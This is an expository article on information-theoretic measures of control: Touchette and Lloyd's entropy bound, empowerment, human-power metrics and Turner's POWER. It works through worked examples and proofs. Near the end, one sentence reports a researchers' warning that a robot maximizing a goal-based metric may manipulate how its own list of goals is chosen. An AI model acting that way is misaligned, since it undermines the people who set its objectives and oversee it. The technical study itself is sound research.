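Touchette and Lloyd analysed a controller that measures an error and subtracts the measured value. If the measurement noise has the same variance as the error, the controller gathers half a bit of information but removes no entropy, because it replaces the error with noise of the same size. If it subtracts only half the measured value, it removes half a bit of entropy, as much as the information it gathered.

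Some systems become less predictable whatever a controller does without observing them. ΔH_blind is then negative, and the controller must keep observing just to hold the state where it is. Touchette and Lloyd simulated this with the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic motion. Their controller adjusted one parameter to keep the state near a target. For one target, uncertainty grew by 0.59 bits per step, so the controller couldn't confine the state to an interval narrower than about 1.5 times its sensor's precision. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a sensor that rounded its readings came close to this limit, while one with Gaussian noise did clearly worse than its own limit.

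Others have extended the bound. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports similar results for physical entropy when a controller observes and acts repeatedly. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to general convex cost functions.

### How much one observed bit can unlock

On the discussion forum LessWrong, Wentworth asked whether a similar limit holds for optimization, so that observing N more bits allows at most N more bits of optimization. To make the question precise, he imagined giving a system a random goal and letting it act. The amount of optimization is then the channel capacity from goals to outcomes, which is the most that an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome.

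The controller with the unknown bit fits the conjecture. A blind controller leaves the bit random and independent of the goal, while one that observes the bit can set it to 0 or 1 as the goal requires. Observing 1 bit therefore adds 1 bit of optimization.

But the conjecture is false. Suppose two control panels each have 1,000 switches for the same 1,000 lamps, which start on or off at random. Only one panel works, a coin toss decides which, and the operator has time to use only one. An operator who sees which panel works can produce any pattern of lamps, so the outcome can carry 1,000 bits about the goal. An operator who can't see this uses the wrong panel half the time, so the outcome carries only 499 bits. Observing one bit, which panel works, therefore adds 501 bits to what the outcome can carry about the goal.

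Wentworth's own counterexample was a channel for a million-bit message, protected by a 50-bit password. The channel's capacity is about a million bits with the password, but only about a billionth of a bit without it, because the message so rarely gets through.

Wentworth also pointed out that a blind system can guess what it would have observed, and this does give a limit. A guess at one bit is right half the time. The blind system therefore keeps at least half of the sighted system's capacity, minus at most 1 bit because the onlooker doesn't know whether the guess was right. It follows that

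sighted capacity ≤ 2 × (blind capacity + 1)

The two panels reach this limit exactly, since 2 × (499 + 1) = 1,000. One observed bit can add any number of bits to the capacity of a system that is already powerful, but it can't do much more than double that capacity.

The panels also obey Touchette and Lloyd's bound. From this start, a blind operator reduces the entropy by 500 bits and a sighted one by 1,000. But the bound compares the sighted operator with a blind one in the most favourable situation, where the same panel always works and there is nothing to find out. A blind operator could then also remove 1,000 bits, so ΔH_blind is 1,000.

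### Who gets the credit

There is some dispute about where the extra bits come from. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), the pseudonymous dr s argued that a small observation has a large effect only if the world is already set up for it. A commenter went further and gave most of the credit to whoever built the mechanism. On this view, building a switch that reduces the possible futures to two takes a great deal of optimization, and whoever uses the switch contributes only 1 bit.

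This holds for a switch with two settings, however elaborate the two futures are, but not for the panels, which, as dr s replied, have as many possible futures as combinations of switches. The builder made it possible to choose a pattern but didn't know the goal, so the operator must have supplied the pattern's 1,000 bits of information about the goal.

Another objection was that the observation is useful only to someone who already knows a lot. A thief with the 40-bit password of the richest player in an online game can do little without understanding the game. dr s agreed and tried to count this knowledge, using a model in which the world is a string of bits and its laws are reversible operations on them. The simplest lock compares two bits and swaps two others if they match. Building it takes three standard three-bit operations, each of which has to specify the addresses of three bits.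 In a world of about a million bits, each address takes 20 bits, so describing a lock that moves a single bit into place takes 180 bits.

Described in full like this, the rules take up more bits than anyone can gain in optimization by using them. But regular rules have shorter descriptions. For example, describing a rule that swaps two whole blocks takes little more than the location and length of each block. Real physical laws are also very regular, which is why knowing the right catalyst for making ammonia can have such large effects. dr s therefore found no fixed limit on the optimization that one observed bit can unlock.

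### Losses over a distance

Wentworth also argued that optimization can only decrease as its effects spread, measuring it here by the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer and the distribution under a baseline. If the machine forces the dial to X7, the dial diverges by 3 bits. A lamp that lights at X4 and above would be on half the time without the machine and is always on with it, so the lamp diverges by 1 bit. If someone reports whether the lamp is on and is wrong one time in ten, the reports diverge by only 0.53 bits.

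To prove that divergence never rises along such a chain, let M₁ be the dial and M₂ the lamp. We can split their joint divergence in two ways:

D(M₁, M₂) = D(M₁) + D(M₂|M₁) = D(M₂) + D(M₁|M₂)

The lamp responds to the dial in the same way with or without the machine, so D(M₂|M₁) is zero. D(M₁|M₂) can't be negative, so D(M₂) is at most D(M₁). As a reader noted, this is a textbook result that also yields a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If the baseline is uniform at every stage, the result implies that the order an optimizer creates tends to decrease over time.

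The proof assumes that the optimizer affects later stages only through the first stage measured, and that everything after that stage works as it does under the baseline. The first assumption can fail if the controller observes the system and we measure only its actions. The controller that sets an unknown bit to 0 flips it half the time, as often as if it tossed a coin. Its actions have zero divergence from coin tosses, but the bit's final distribution diverges from the baseline by 1 bit. The first stage must therefore include what the controller observed. The divergence of observation and action together is 1 bit, which is their mutual information.

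The limit also depends on the baseline. Wentworth imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second, or 36 million in an hour. If random inputs would produce an event with probability below 1 in 2^36,000,000, no player can make that event likely within the hour. A commenter objected that the natural baseline is a player who presses nothing. Any input then has infinite divergence from the baseline, and the limit disappears.

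### What this implies for optimization power

Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies to the entropy of the whole distribution of outcomes, but optimization power depends only on the distribution's ranked tail. The bound therefore limits optimization power only under certain conditions.

Suppose the starting state follows the baseline, all N outcomes are equally likely under it, and a machine *guarantees* a result at least as good as x. If k outcomes are that good, the final entropy is at most log₂ k. The entropy has therefore fallen by at least log₂(N/k), which is the score of x:

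OP(x) ≤ ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

For a machine that can only turn the dial, ΔH_blind is 0. It has to observe at least 1 bit to guarantee X4 or better, and 3 bits to guarantee X7. One bit is enough for X4 because the machine only needs to know whether the dial is in the lower half and, if so, turn it by four positions. The limit doesn't hold without the guarantee, because lucky outcomes also score above zero, and the undisturbed dial averages 1.09 bits with no observation.

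The limit also fails when the baseline is uneven. Suppose a controller can flip the switch that ends at "saved" with probability 1/8 if left alone. A controller that looks first can always get "saved" and score 3 bits, but looking provides only 0.54 bits, the switch's baseline entropy. A controller that always flips the switch without looking gets "saved" with probability 7/8, averages 2.63 bits, and leaves the entropy unchanged.

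For any baseline, if a system guarantees an outcome at least as good as x, its outcome distribution must have a KL divergence from the baseline of at least OP(x) bits. The system raises the probability of such an outcome from 2^(−OP(x)) to 1, so the distributions over whether it occurs diverge by exactly OP(x) bits. Ignoring all other details of the outcome can't increase the divergence, so the full distributions must diverge by at least as much.

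Needing more information does not imply a higher score. A machine that turns the dial to X0 requires 3 bits of observation but scores 0. Entropy does not depend on the ranking, so useless actions can also weaken the bound. If the machine gains a button that drops the dial to X0 from any position, ΔH_blind rises to 3 bits. The bound then no longer implies that a machine must observe anything to always reach X7, even though turning the dial there still takes 3 bits of observation.

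*Proof Explained* suggests looking for a version of the bound that uses expected utility, but simply replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't work. A controller's expected gain is an average over combinations of starting state and action, so it can't exceed the gain from the best combination. A blind controller that always takes that action achieves the same gain if it starts from that state. The maximum gain for blind controllers is therefore at least as high as any sighted controller's gain, so the bound never implies that a controller needs to observe the state.

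### Bits of control per joule

Observation also requires energy if the controller reuses its memory. After setting the unknown bit to 0, the controller still holds a record of the old value, which it must erase before reusing that memory. By Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing a bit releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

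Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns energy into control. Their measure is

η = the largest possible value of I(A;O) / E[c(A)]

where A is a sequence of actions, O is what the system's sensors register at the end, and E[c(A)] is the expected energy cost in joules. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. They call it empowerment per joule, since empowerment is the largest value of I(A;O) when energy is ignored.

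The number of bits transmitted per joule depends heavily on which energy use is counted. Suppose a machine can press a button, which uses 1 joule, or wait, which uses none, and its sensors always show which it did. If it presses half the time, it transmits 1 bit per action and uses half a joule on average, or 2 bits per joule. If it presses once in a hundred times, it transmits 8.1 bits per joule, and the ratio grows without limit as presses become rarer. If running the machine uses another joule per action, whether it presses or waits, the highest possible ratio is 0.69 bits per joule.

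Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy the system uses, including for sensing and computing, and reporting separately the energy it uses when idle. They prefer a curve showing the most control information available at each energy budget to a single ratio, because the ratio is so sensitive to actions that use almost no energy.

Takahashi and Hayashi define a matching measure for learning, the information about its environment that a system newly stores per joule. If the system reuses its memory and its own entropy returns to the same level after each cycle, learning can't exceed about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat at room temperature. The limit disappears if the system receives blank memory from outside without using energy to obtain it, because it can then copy information into that memory reversibly, with arbitrarily little heat. For control, they offer the same figure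 only as a plausible yardstick and don't derive a limit.

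## Empowerment: influence measured without a goal

Takahashi and Hayashi's ratio divides an amount of control by the energy used to exert it. The numerator is empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry to what it later senses. Calculating empowerment requires no preference ordering, utility function or baseline, so it avoids several choices that cause trouble for optimization power, but it requires others, especially about what the agent can sense.

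The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one quantity that could guide any organism when it has no particular goal. The sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance have little in common, except that more of each brings more options. Counting the available actions would not capture this, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the agent's actions as the input of a communication channel and its later sensor reading as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

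E = max I(Aⁿ; S′)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses.

Empowerment depends on the current state, the available actions and their effects (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*), but not on the agent's actual policy. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the body that remains. Empowerment is a capacity, which the information carried by the agent's real behaviour can equal but not exceed. Because the policy does not affect this capacity, an agent that "maximizes empowerment" does so by moving to states where the capacity is higher.

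### Horizon, sensors and feedback

The number of steps n is the horizon, which Klyubin and colleagues regard as the measure's main free variable. A predator chasing its prey loses options in the short term, because it uses time and energy, but gains options once it has eaten. The chase therefore scores badly over a short horizon but well over a long enough one.

The sensor determines which results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if the sensor records only which page is open, but a different result if it also records which hand moved. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it.

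The formula also assumes that the agent settles on the whole sequence of actions in advance. The machine that can only turn the dial has zero empowerment if it doesn't know the starting position, because no turn changes the odds of where the dial ends up. If the machine first observes the dial, it can reach any position and has 3 bits of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues call such knowledge the context, and average the empowerment over the situations that the context distinguishes. This average is never lower than the empowerment without the context.

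Observing during the sequence can help in the same way. Suppose the machine can turn the dial twice and gets a reading in between. Fixed sequences still give 0 bits, but letting the second turn depend on the reading gives 3 bits. Most published calculations use fixed sequences because they are simpler.

### Calculating empowerment

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading. This entropy is greatest when all reachable readings are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the base-two logarithm of the number of reachable readings. Csaky (2026) states this result as a lemma in *Prediction and Empowerment*.

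An agent on a large square grid can sense its exact position, and at each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. There are 25 sequences of two actions, but from the middle of the grid they lead to only 13 different cells, so the agent's two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. On an unlimited grid, n steps can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so empowerment grows only logarithmically with n.

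When actions have noisy effects, counting the reachable states is not enough to calculate empowerment. Suppose a device has one button to turn a lamp on and another to turn it off, and each does the opposite 10% of the time. The lamp has two states, but the empowerment is only 0.53 bits. The best strategy is to press both buttons equally often, which gives the lamp's state 1 bit of entropy, but 0.47 bits of that remain even if we know which button the agent pressed. If the buttons did the opposite half the time, the empowerment would be zero. If they always did the opposite, it would be 1 bit, because the agent could press the other button.

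Pressing the buttons equally often is best here because they are equally reliable. For the general case, researchers use an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972:

1. Start with a distribution that gives every action some probability.
2. Calculate the overall distribution of readings that it produces.
3. For each action a, calculate D(a), the KL divergence of the readings that follow a from this overall distribution.
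4. Multiply each action's probability by 2^D(a), rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and return to step 2.

The algorithm shifts probability towards actions with more distinctive effects. At each step, the mutual information is a lower bound on the capacity and the largest D(a) is an upper bound, so the algorithm can stop when the two are close enough.

Suppose the "on" button always works, while the "off" button turns the lamp off only half the time and otherwise leaves it on. If the agent presses them equally often, the lamp is on with probability 3/4. The divergences are 0.42 bits for "on" and 0.21 for "off", and the mutual information is 0.31. The first update raises the probability of pressing "on" to 0.54. Further updates bring it to 0.6, where both divergences equal the device's empowerment, 0.32 bits.

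### The link with optimization power

Empowerment is an upper limit on optimization power if the world is deterministic, the baseline makes all the readings that the agent can reach equally likely, and the ranking covers those readings. An agent with E bits of empowerment can reach 2^E readings, each with a baseline probability of 2^(−E). If the ranking has no ties, reaching the best reading scores exactly E bits, and reaching any other scores less. The agent in the middle of the grid can therefore score up to 3.70 bits, whichever cell it prefers. If the ranking has ties, the limit still holds, but the agent may be unable to reach it.

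With other baselines, the agent can get a higher or lower score than this for reaching the cell it most prefers. The table assumes the agent starts near the middle of a 10-by-10 board.

| Baseline | Two cells straight ahead | One cell diagonally | Starting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 reachable cells equally likely | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Two random actions | 4.64 | 3.64 | 2.32 |
| All 100 cells equally likely | 6.64 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
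| The agent stays put | infinite | infinite | 0 |

Two random actions take the agent two cells straight ahead in one case out of 25 and back to its starting cell in five. If all 100 cells are treated as equally likely, the agent also gets credit for avoiding 87 cells it could not have reached.

The lead weight inside the dial is the extreme case. It has no alternative actions, so its empowerment is zero, but it scores 3 bits against the undisturbed dial. If the baseline is restricted to outcomes the weight can reach, it contains only X7, and the weight scores 0 bits.

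The limit also fails in a noisy world. The device that errs 10% of the time has 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the agent prefers the lamp on and the baseline makes both states equally likely, pressing "on" scores 1 bit nine times in ten, so it averages 0.9 bits, which is more than the device's empowerment.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm provides a link that holds even under noise, with KL divergence in place of optimization power. When the algorithm converges, the outcome distribution of every action in use diverges from the overall outcome distribution by E bits, and no action produces a larger divergence. With any other distribution as the baseline, at least one action produces a divergence of E bits or more. Empowerment is therefore the largest KL divergence any of the agent's actions can produce, measured from the baseline that makes this maximum as small as possible.

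### Boxes, mazes and a balanced pole

The first experiments tested whether high empowerment coincides with situations that people would call useful or interesting. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) places a box on an unlimited grid and calculates the agent's five-step empowerment from each cell. Without the box, empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. A box that the agent can't move blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that it can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then choose among combinations of its own position and the box's. The increase disappears if the agent can't sense the pushable box.

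In the same paper's 10-by-10 maze, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be higher in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. The maps of empowerment and average distance would differ if a predator entered the maze. Klyubin and colleagues suggested treating all of an agent's actions as having the same effect once it is dead, so that its empowerment drops to zero.

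Another experiment used empowerment to design an agent's sensor. A source on a grid emitted a signal that weakened with distance. The agent had up to 20 detectors within a 21-by-21 square around it, and its sensor reported which detector received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and removed detectors to raise four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each detector. For agents that started at the source, Klyubin and colleagues obtained clusters of detectors that tracked the agent's position and gave 4.32 bits of empowerment, the maximum for 20 readings. For agents that started far away, the detectors formed arcs that tracked only the direction of the source. In the 2008 paper, they moved the starting point outwards one cell at a time and found that arcs replaced clusters about 12 cells from the source.

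The 2008 paper also simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Its sensor recorded the pole's angle in 101 intervals, and its horizon was ten pushes, which allow 1,024 sequences. At each step it chose the push that led to the highest expected empowerment. This kept the pole upright, although balancing was not part of the controller's objective. Once the pole leans too far, no sequence of pushes can change where it ends up, and empowerment falls to zero. Empowerment was highest, by 0.07 bits, when the pole was leaning but swinging back towards upright, a state the controller could not reach and maintain.

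Klyubin and colleagues ran an experiment with a real Sony robot dog, which tilted its head at random every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. They repeatedly placed a book there and took it away, then searched for a two-state memory that would raise the robot's empowerment when used as context. When knowing whether the book was there made a substantial difference to empowerment, the best memories usually did nearly as well as direct knowledge of the book would have.

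These results show that one formula can give sensible answers in very different settings, but the researchers chose the sensors. If the cart's sensor had recorded only its position on the track, keeping the pole up would probably have done little to increase empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, proposed that evolved organisms behave as if they maximize empowerment when they have no specific goal, and that evolution tends to increase it. They acknowledged that the existing work was not conclusive evidence for either hypothesis.

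### Real and believed control

An agent that estimates its own empowerment has to use its beliefs about what its actions do. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the believed ones. The user of the unreliable lamp has 0.53 bits of objective empowerment. A user who thinks the buttons never fail has 1 bit of subjective empowerment, and one who thinks the buttons are disconnected has none. Neither number measures how much control a person with mistaken beliefs can exercise, and Wilson and colleagues have no working definition of that control.

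Their example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can enter either arm, where it is then trapped, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. The agent's beliefs about the maze are correct, so its subjective and objective empowerment are equal. At the start it has 1 bit of empowerment, because both arms offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so its only distinguishable choices are entering an arm and visiting the cue. Once it is trapped in an arm, it has 0 bits. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, so it has log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits.

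Wilson and colleagues interpret these values as low, intermediate and high agency. But the same agent with the same preferences can have any of the three values, depending on where it is in the maze. The differences between the values reflect the agent's situation more than what kind of system it is.

The paper also separates potential empowerment, the usual capacity, from actual empowerment, which accounts for the agent's preferences. A footballer could kick the ball in many directions, but in front of an open goal will choose only one. Similarly, an agent that always goes to the cue and then to the cheese has zero actual empowerment, even though it reaches its goal every time.

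### Counting attainable goals

Several researchers have replaced distinguishable readings with goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted an objective that would lead AI systems to preserve people's power without having to guess what each person wants. Their metric is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, and the sum covers all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ controls how much reliability matters. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

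For example, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit for any ζ. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes, the person can attain each outcome with probability 1/2. With ζ = 1, the sum is 2 and the person still has 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 and the person has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham recommend setting ζ above 1 so that a machine has an incentive to reduce uncertainty. In their full metric, V(g) also depends on a model of the person's habits, mistakes and expectations of others.

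Heitzig and Potham show that E ≤ W for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, if every outcome counts as one goal and ζ = 1. The proof is short. V(s) is then the highest probability with which any action produces outcome s. Let p(s) be the overall probability of s under the distribution that achieves the capacity. Replacing each action's probability of producing s with V(s) can only increase the mutual information, so

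E ≤ Σ p(s) · log₂(V(s)/p(s)) ≤ log₂ Σ V(s) = W

The second step holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. In a deterministic world, E and W are equal. With the device that errs 10% of the time, the person can get whichever lamp state they choose with probability 0.9, so W is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, while E is 0.53 bits.

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, found a limit in the other direction. They consider an observer who watches what happens and tries to infer which goal the person was pursuing. The mutual information between the goal and the course of events is the goal revelation. They prove that

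floor from attainability ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here covers the whole course of events and lets the person react along the way. The lower bound on empowerment rises with W, and calculating it requires equally likely goals, no two of which can be attained together. An observer guesses that the person's goal was the one they attained. If people often attain their goals, this guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality converts the observer's error rate into a minimum amount of information. With two goals that people attain 90% of the time, the lower bound is 0.53 bits. If people can attain any of N goals with certainty, their empowerment is at least log₂ N.

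Goal revelation can be high even when people don't get what they want. Suppose an interface delivers whichever of two goals the user pursues 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. The goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the connections without telling the user, so that pursuing one goal produces the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the user never attains the goal they pursue. Empowerment doesn't change either, because it measures what someone could do if they knew which action had which effect.

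Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The situations came in groups of 50, and the situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 57.8% of the groups. The simulation favoured agreement between the two measures, since every outcome was also a possible goal and no connections were swapped.

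For goals that can overlap, they derive another lower bound from how often people attain the goal they pursue and how many goals an average episode satisfies. Suppose there are four equally common goals, people attain theirs 90% of the time, and an episode satisfies 1.2 goals on average. A goal picked at random would then be satisfied 30% of the time. The KL divergence between a 90% and a 30% success rate is 1.15 bits, so goal revelation and empowerment must each be at least that high. Someone can estimate this bound from records of how people use a system, without modelling what they would have done with other goals.

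### Averaging value over goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). It averages the value that an optimal agent could obtain from a state over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R gives each state a number, V*(s) is the largest expected total reward obtainable from s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can't change. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

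Suppose an agent has to choose one of k places and stay there forever, and the reward for each place is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the place with the highest reward, which averages k/(k + 1).

| Places to choose from | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.86 |
| 13 | 3.70 | 0.93 |

Both measures increase with the number of options, but POWER levels off because a thirteenth place is rarely much better than the best of the other twelve. POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards. If all places always have the same reward as each other, having 13 to choose from is no better than having one, and POWER stays at 0.50. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies POWER by ten but leaves empowerment unchanged. An advantage of using rewards is that POWER can leave out differences between outcomes that none of the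 reward functions distinguish.

### Unused options and worthless control

One objection to empowerment is that it measures what an agent could do, not what it does. The agent in the middle of the grid has 3.70 bits of empowerment even if it chooses among the 13 cells at random. If it does, it averages only 1.20 bits of optimization power, given the uniform baseline and a preference ordering without ties.

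Klyubin and colleagues accept the distinction and recommend highly empowered states as good starting points for goals that may come up later. For example, a controller that has been balancing a pole can easily make it fall to the right if someone wants that, while a controller whose pole has already fallen can't raise it again. This justifies seeking empowerment when the goal is unknown, but empowerment still doesn't measure optimization.

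A second difficulty is that empowerment depends on the sensor's resolution. Suppose an agent can set a lever anywhere along a scale. If its sensor distinguishes ten positions, the agent has 3.32 bits of empowerment. If the sensor distinguishes a thousand, the agent has 9.97 bits with the same lever. By contrast, splitting an outcome leaves optimization power unchanged if the new outcomes keep its rank and their baseline probabilities add up to the original's.

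Extra sensor detail changes empowerment only if it reveals more about what the agent did. If a sensor also records random static that the agent can't influence, empowerment stays the same.

For continuous quantities, researchers usually add noise to the sensor, because otherwise the capacity could be infinite. The amount of noise sets the resolution. If the agent's effect is much larger than the noise, halving the noise's standard deviation adds about one bit for each dimension the agent controls independently.

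The choice of sensor can also change which behaviour maximizes empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated a flock of 125 agents that each maximized their own empowerment. The flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In an earlier model by other researchers, agents kept as many different future views available as possible, and they flew together in the same direction. Shah and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of sensors matters, although the two models also differ in other ways.

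The original answer to this problem is that an organism's body determines its sensors, so nobody has to choose them. That works fairly well for a bacterium with known receptors, but less well for a simulated agent or a company. Wilson and colleagues found that in a standard software version of their maze, which also records the agent's position, the agent has maximal empowerment at the start, before it knows where the cheese is. They propose counting only observations about which the agent has preferences. This would solve the problem in the maze, but the measure would then depend on the agent's goals.

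Empowerment also counts control over things that nobody values. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this in 2005 with the example of an animal that lives in complete darkness. Selection that favored empowerment and penalized sensors would remove the animal's eyes. But if the animal could produce a flash and see it, selection would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash was useless.

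Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a numerical example in which a robot must choose between two ways to assist a person with four possible goals. In the first, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each of three steps, but the switches don't affect any of the goals. There are 8³ = 512 possible histories, so the person has 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the person can attain any one of the four goals. Histories differ only in which goal the person attains, if any, and when, so there are 13 histories and 3.70 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches, and its preference for them grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

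A longer horizon can help if the useless control eventually harms the agent, as it might if the flash attracted predators. It doesn't help with harmless switches. Another approach is to combine empowerment with a specific task. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did this for the task of swinging simulated pendulums upright, with no feedback until they were nearly upright. The combination succeeded at least as often as either objective alone. Csaky instead proposes ignoring a controllable factor unless changing it would help the agent discover relevant facts or affect its reward.

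Heitzig and Potham's metric and POWER don't count the useless switches if the chosen goals or rewards don't involve them. But someone has to choose those goals or rewards, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximizes a goal-based metric may be able to manipulate how its own list of goals is chosen.

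## Attributing goals because they improve prediction

Computing optimization power or the utility-based scores requires knowing what the system prefers. An observer who finds an unfamiliar machine beside the dial must infer its preferences from its behavior. If the machine leaves the dial at X2, the result scores 0.42 bits under the ranking used so far, but 3 bits under a ranking that puts X2 first. An observer who always picks the ranking that gives the highest score will conclude that every system optimizes perfectly.

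Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Measuring Optimization Power* with the example of 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string of heads and tails. If a mind wanted exactly that string and ranked it first, the string would score 30 bits, but any of the other billion or so possible strings would score the same under a ranking that put it first. Yudkowsky and several later researchers concluded that an observer should attribute a goal to a system only if the goal helps predict what the system does.

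### Dennett's stances

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting things. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will act on them (Dennett, quoted in *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). This can work whether or not anything inside the thing resembles a belief. Dennett also described a design stance, which the formal work below leaves out.

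Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The case for the intentional stance is strong for a game-playing computer, and their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the current board, without searching ahead. Even so, a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

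The better stance also depends on how much physics the observer knows and which kind of calculation they find easier. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* claims that agency is relative to a frame of reference, and applies this claim to Dennett's puzzle of how to decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency.

### Every behaviour maximizes something

If nothing limits the choice of goal, the intentional stance always succeeds. As Vanessa Kosoy explains in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, for any policy there is a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, which makes the policy optimal in every environment.

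Suppose a machine leaves the dial at X3, X6, X0 and X5 on four successive mornings. A utility function that gives 1 to this sequence and 0 to all others makes the machine a perfect maximizer. An observer can also explain the sequence with an ordinary utility function, by supposing that the machine expects a disaster if it does anything else. Kosoy says that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. Kosoy disagrees, because contrived goals are as complicated as the behaviour they explain.

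Picking out one sequence of four positions on the dial takes 12 bits, the same as listing the positions. Similarly, for any policy that a program can compute, adding a few lines to the program gives a utility function that rewards agreement with its output. The new program is slightly longer than the old one, so attributing this goal doesn't shorten the description of the policy.

### Paying for a goal

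Yudkowsky's criterion makes the observer pay for the goal. Imagine sending someone a message that describes a series of events. Naming what a mind wants and how powerful it is makes the message longer, but it may allow a shorter description of the events. The intentional stance is worth taking only if

bits to name the goal + bits to name the power + bits for the events, given both < bits for the events alone

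The eight positions of the dial have 8! = 40,320 possible rankings without ties, so specifying one takes 15.3 bits. Specifying the machine's power, as the lowest-ranked position it ever stops at, takes another 3 bits. If the machine spins the dial every morning until it reaches the upper half of the ranking, each result takes 2 bits to report instead of 3, so including the goal makes the total description shorter from the 19th morning on. If the machine always reaches X7, the results need no further description, and the total is shorter from the 7th morning on.

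Yudkowsky added the condition that no better description avoids mentioning optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can say that without adding that it wants to land heads. Likewise, "the dial always stops at X7" takes 3 bits instead of 18.3 and predicts just as well. Even the machine that settles for the upper half has a shorter description that doesn't mention a goal. Stating which of the eight positions ever occur takes 8 bits, one for each position, and saves as many bits every morning as stating the goal does.

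When the situation never varies, attributing a goal is therefore unlikely to work better than describing the output directly. Yudkowsky similarly told a reader that, for a single problem, stating the goal may compress the message no better than stating the output. Goals are more useful when a system can be disturbed in more ways than an observer can follow in detail, but the observer can still predict where it ends up. For example, if any of ten roads may be closed, the friend driving to the airport could face 1,024 combinations of closures. A list of turns would need an entry for each combination, while "heading for the airport" covers them all.

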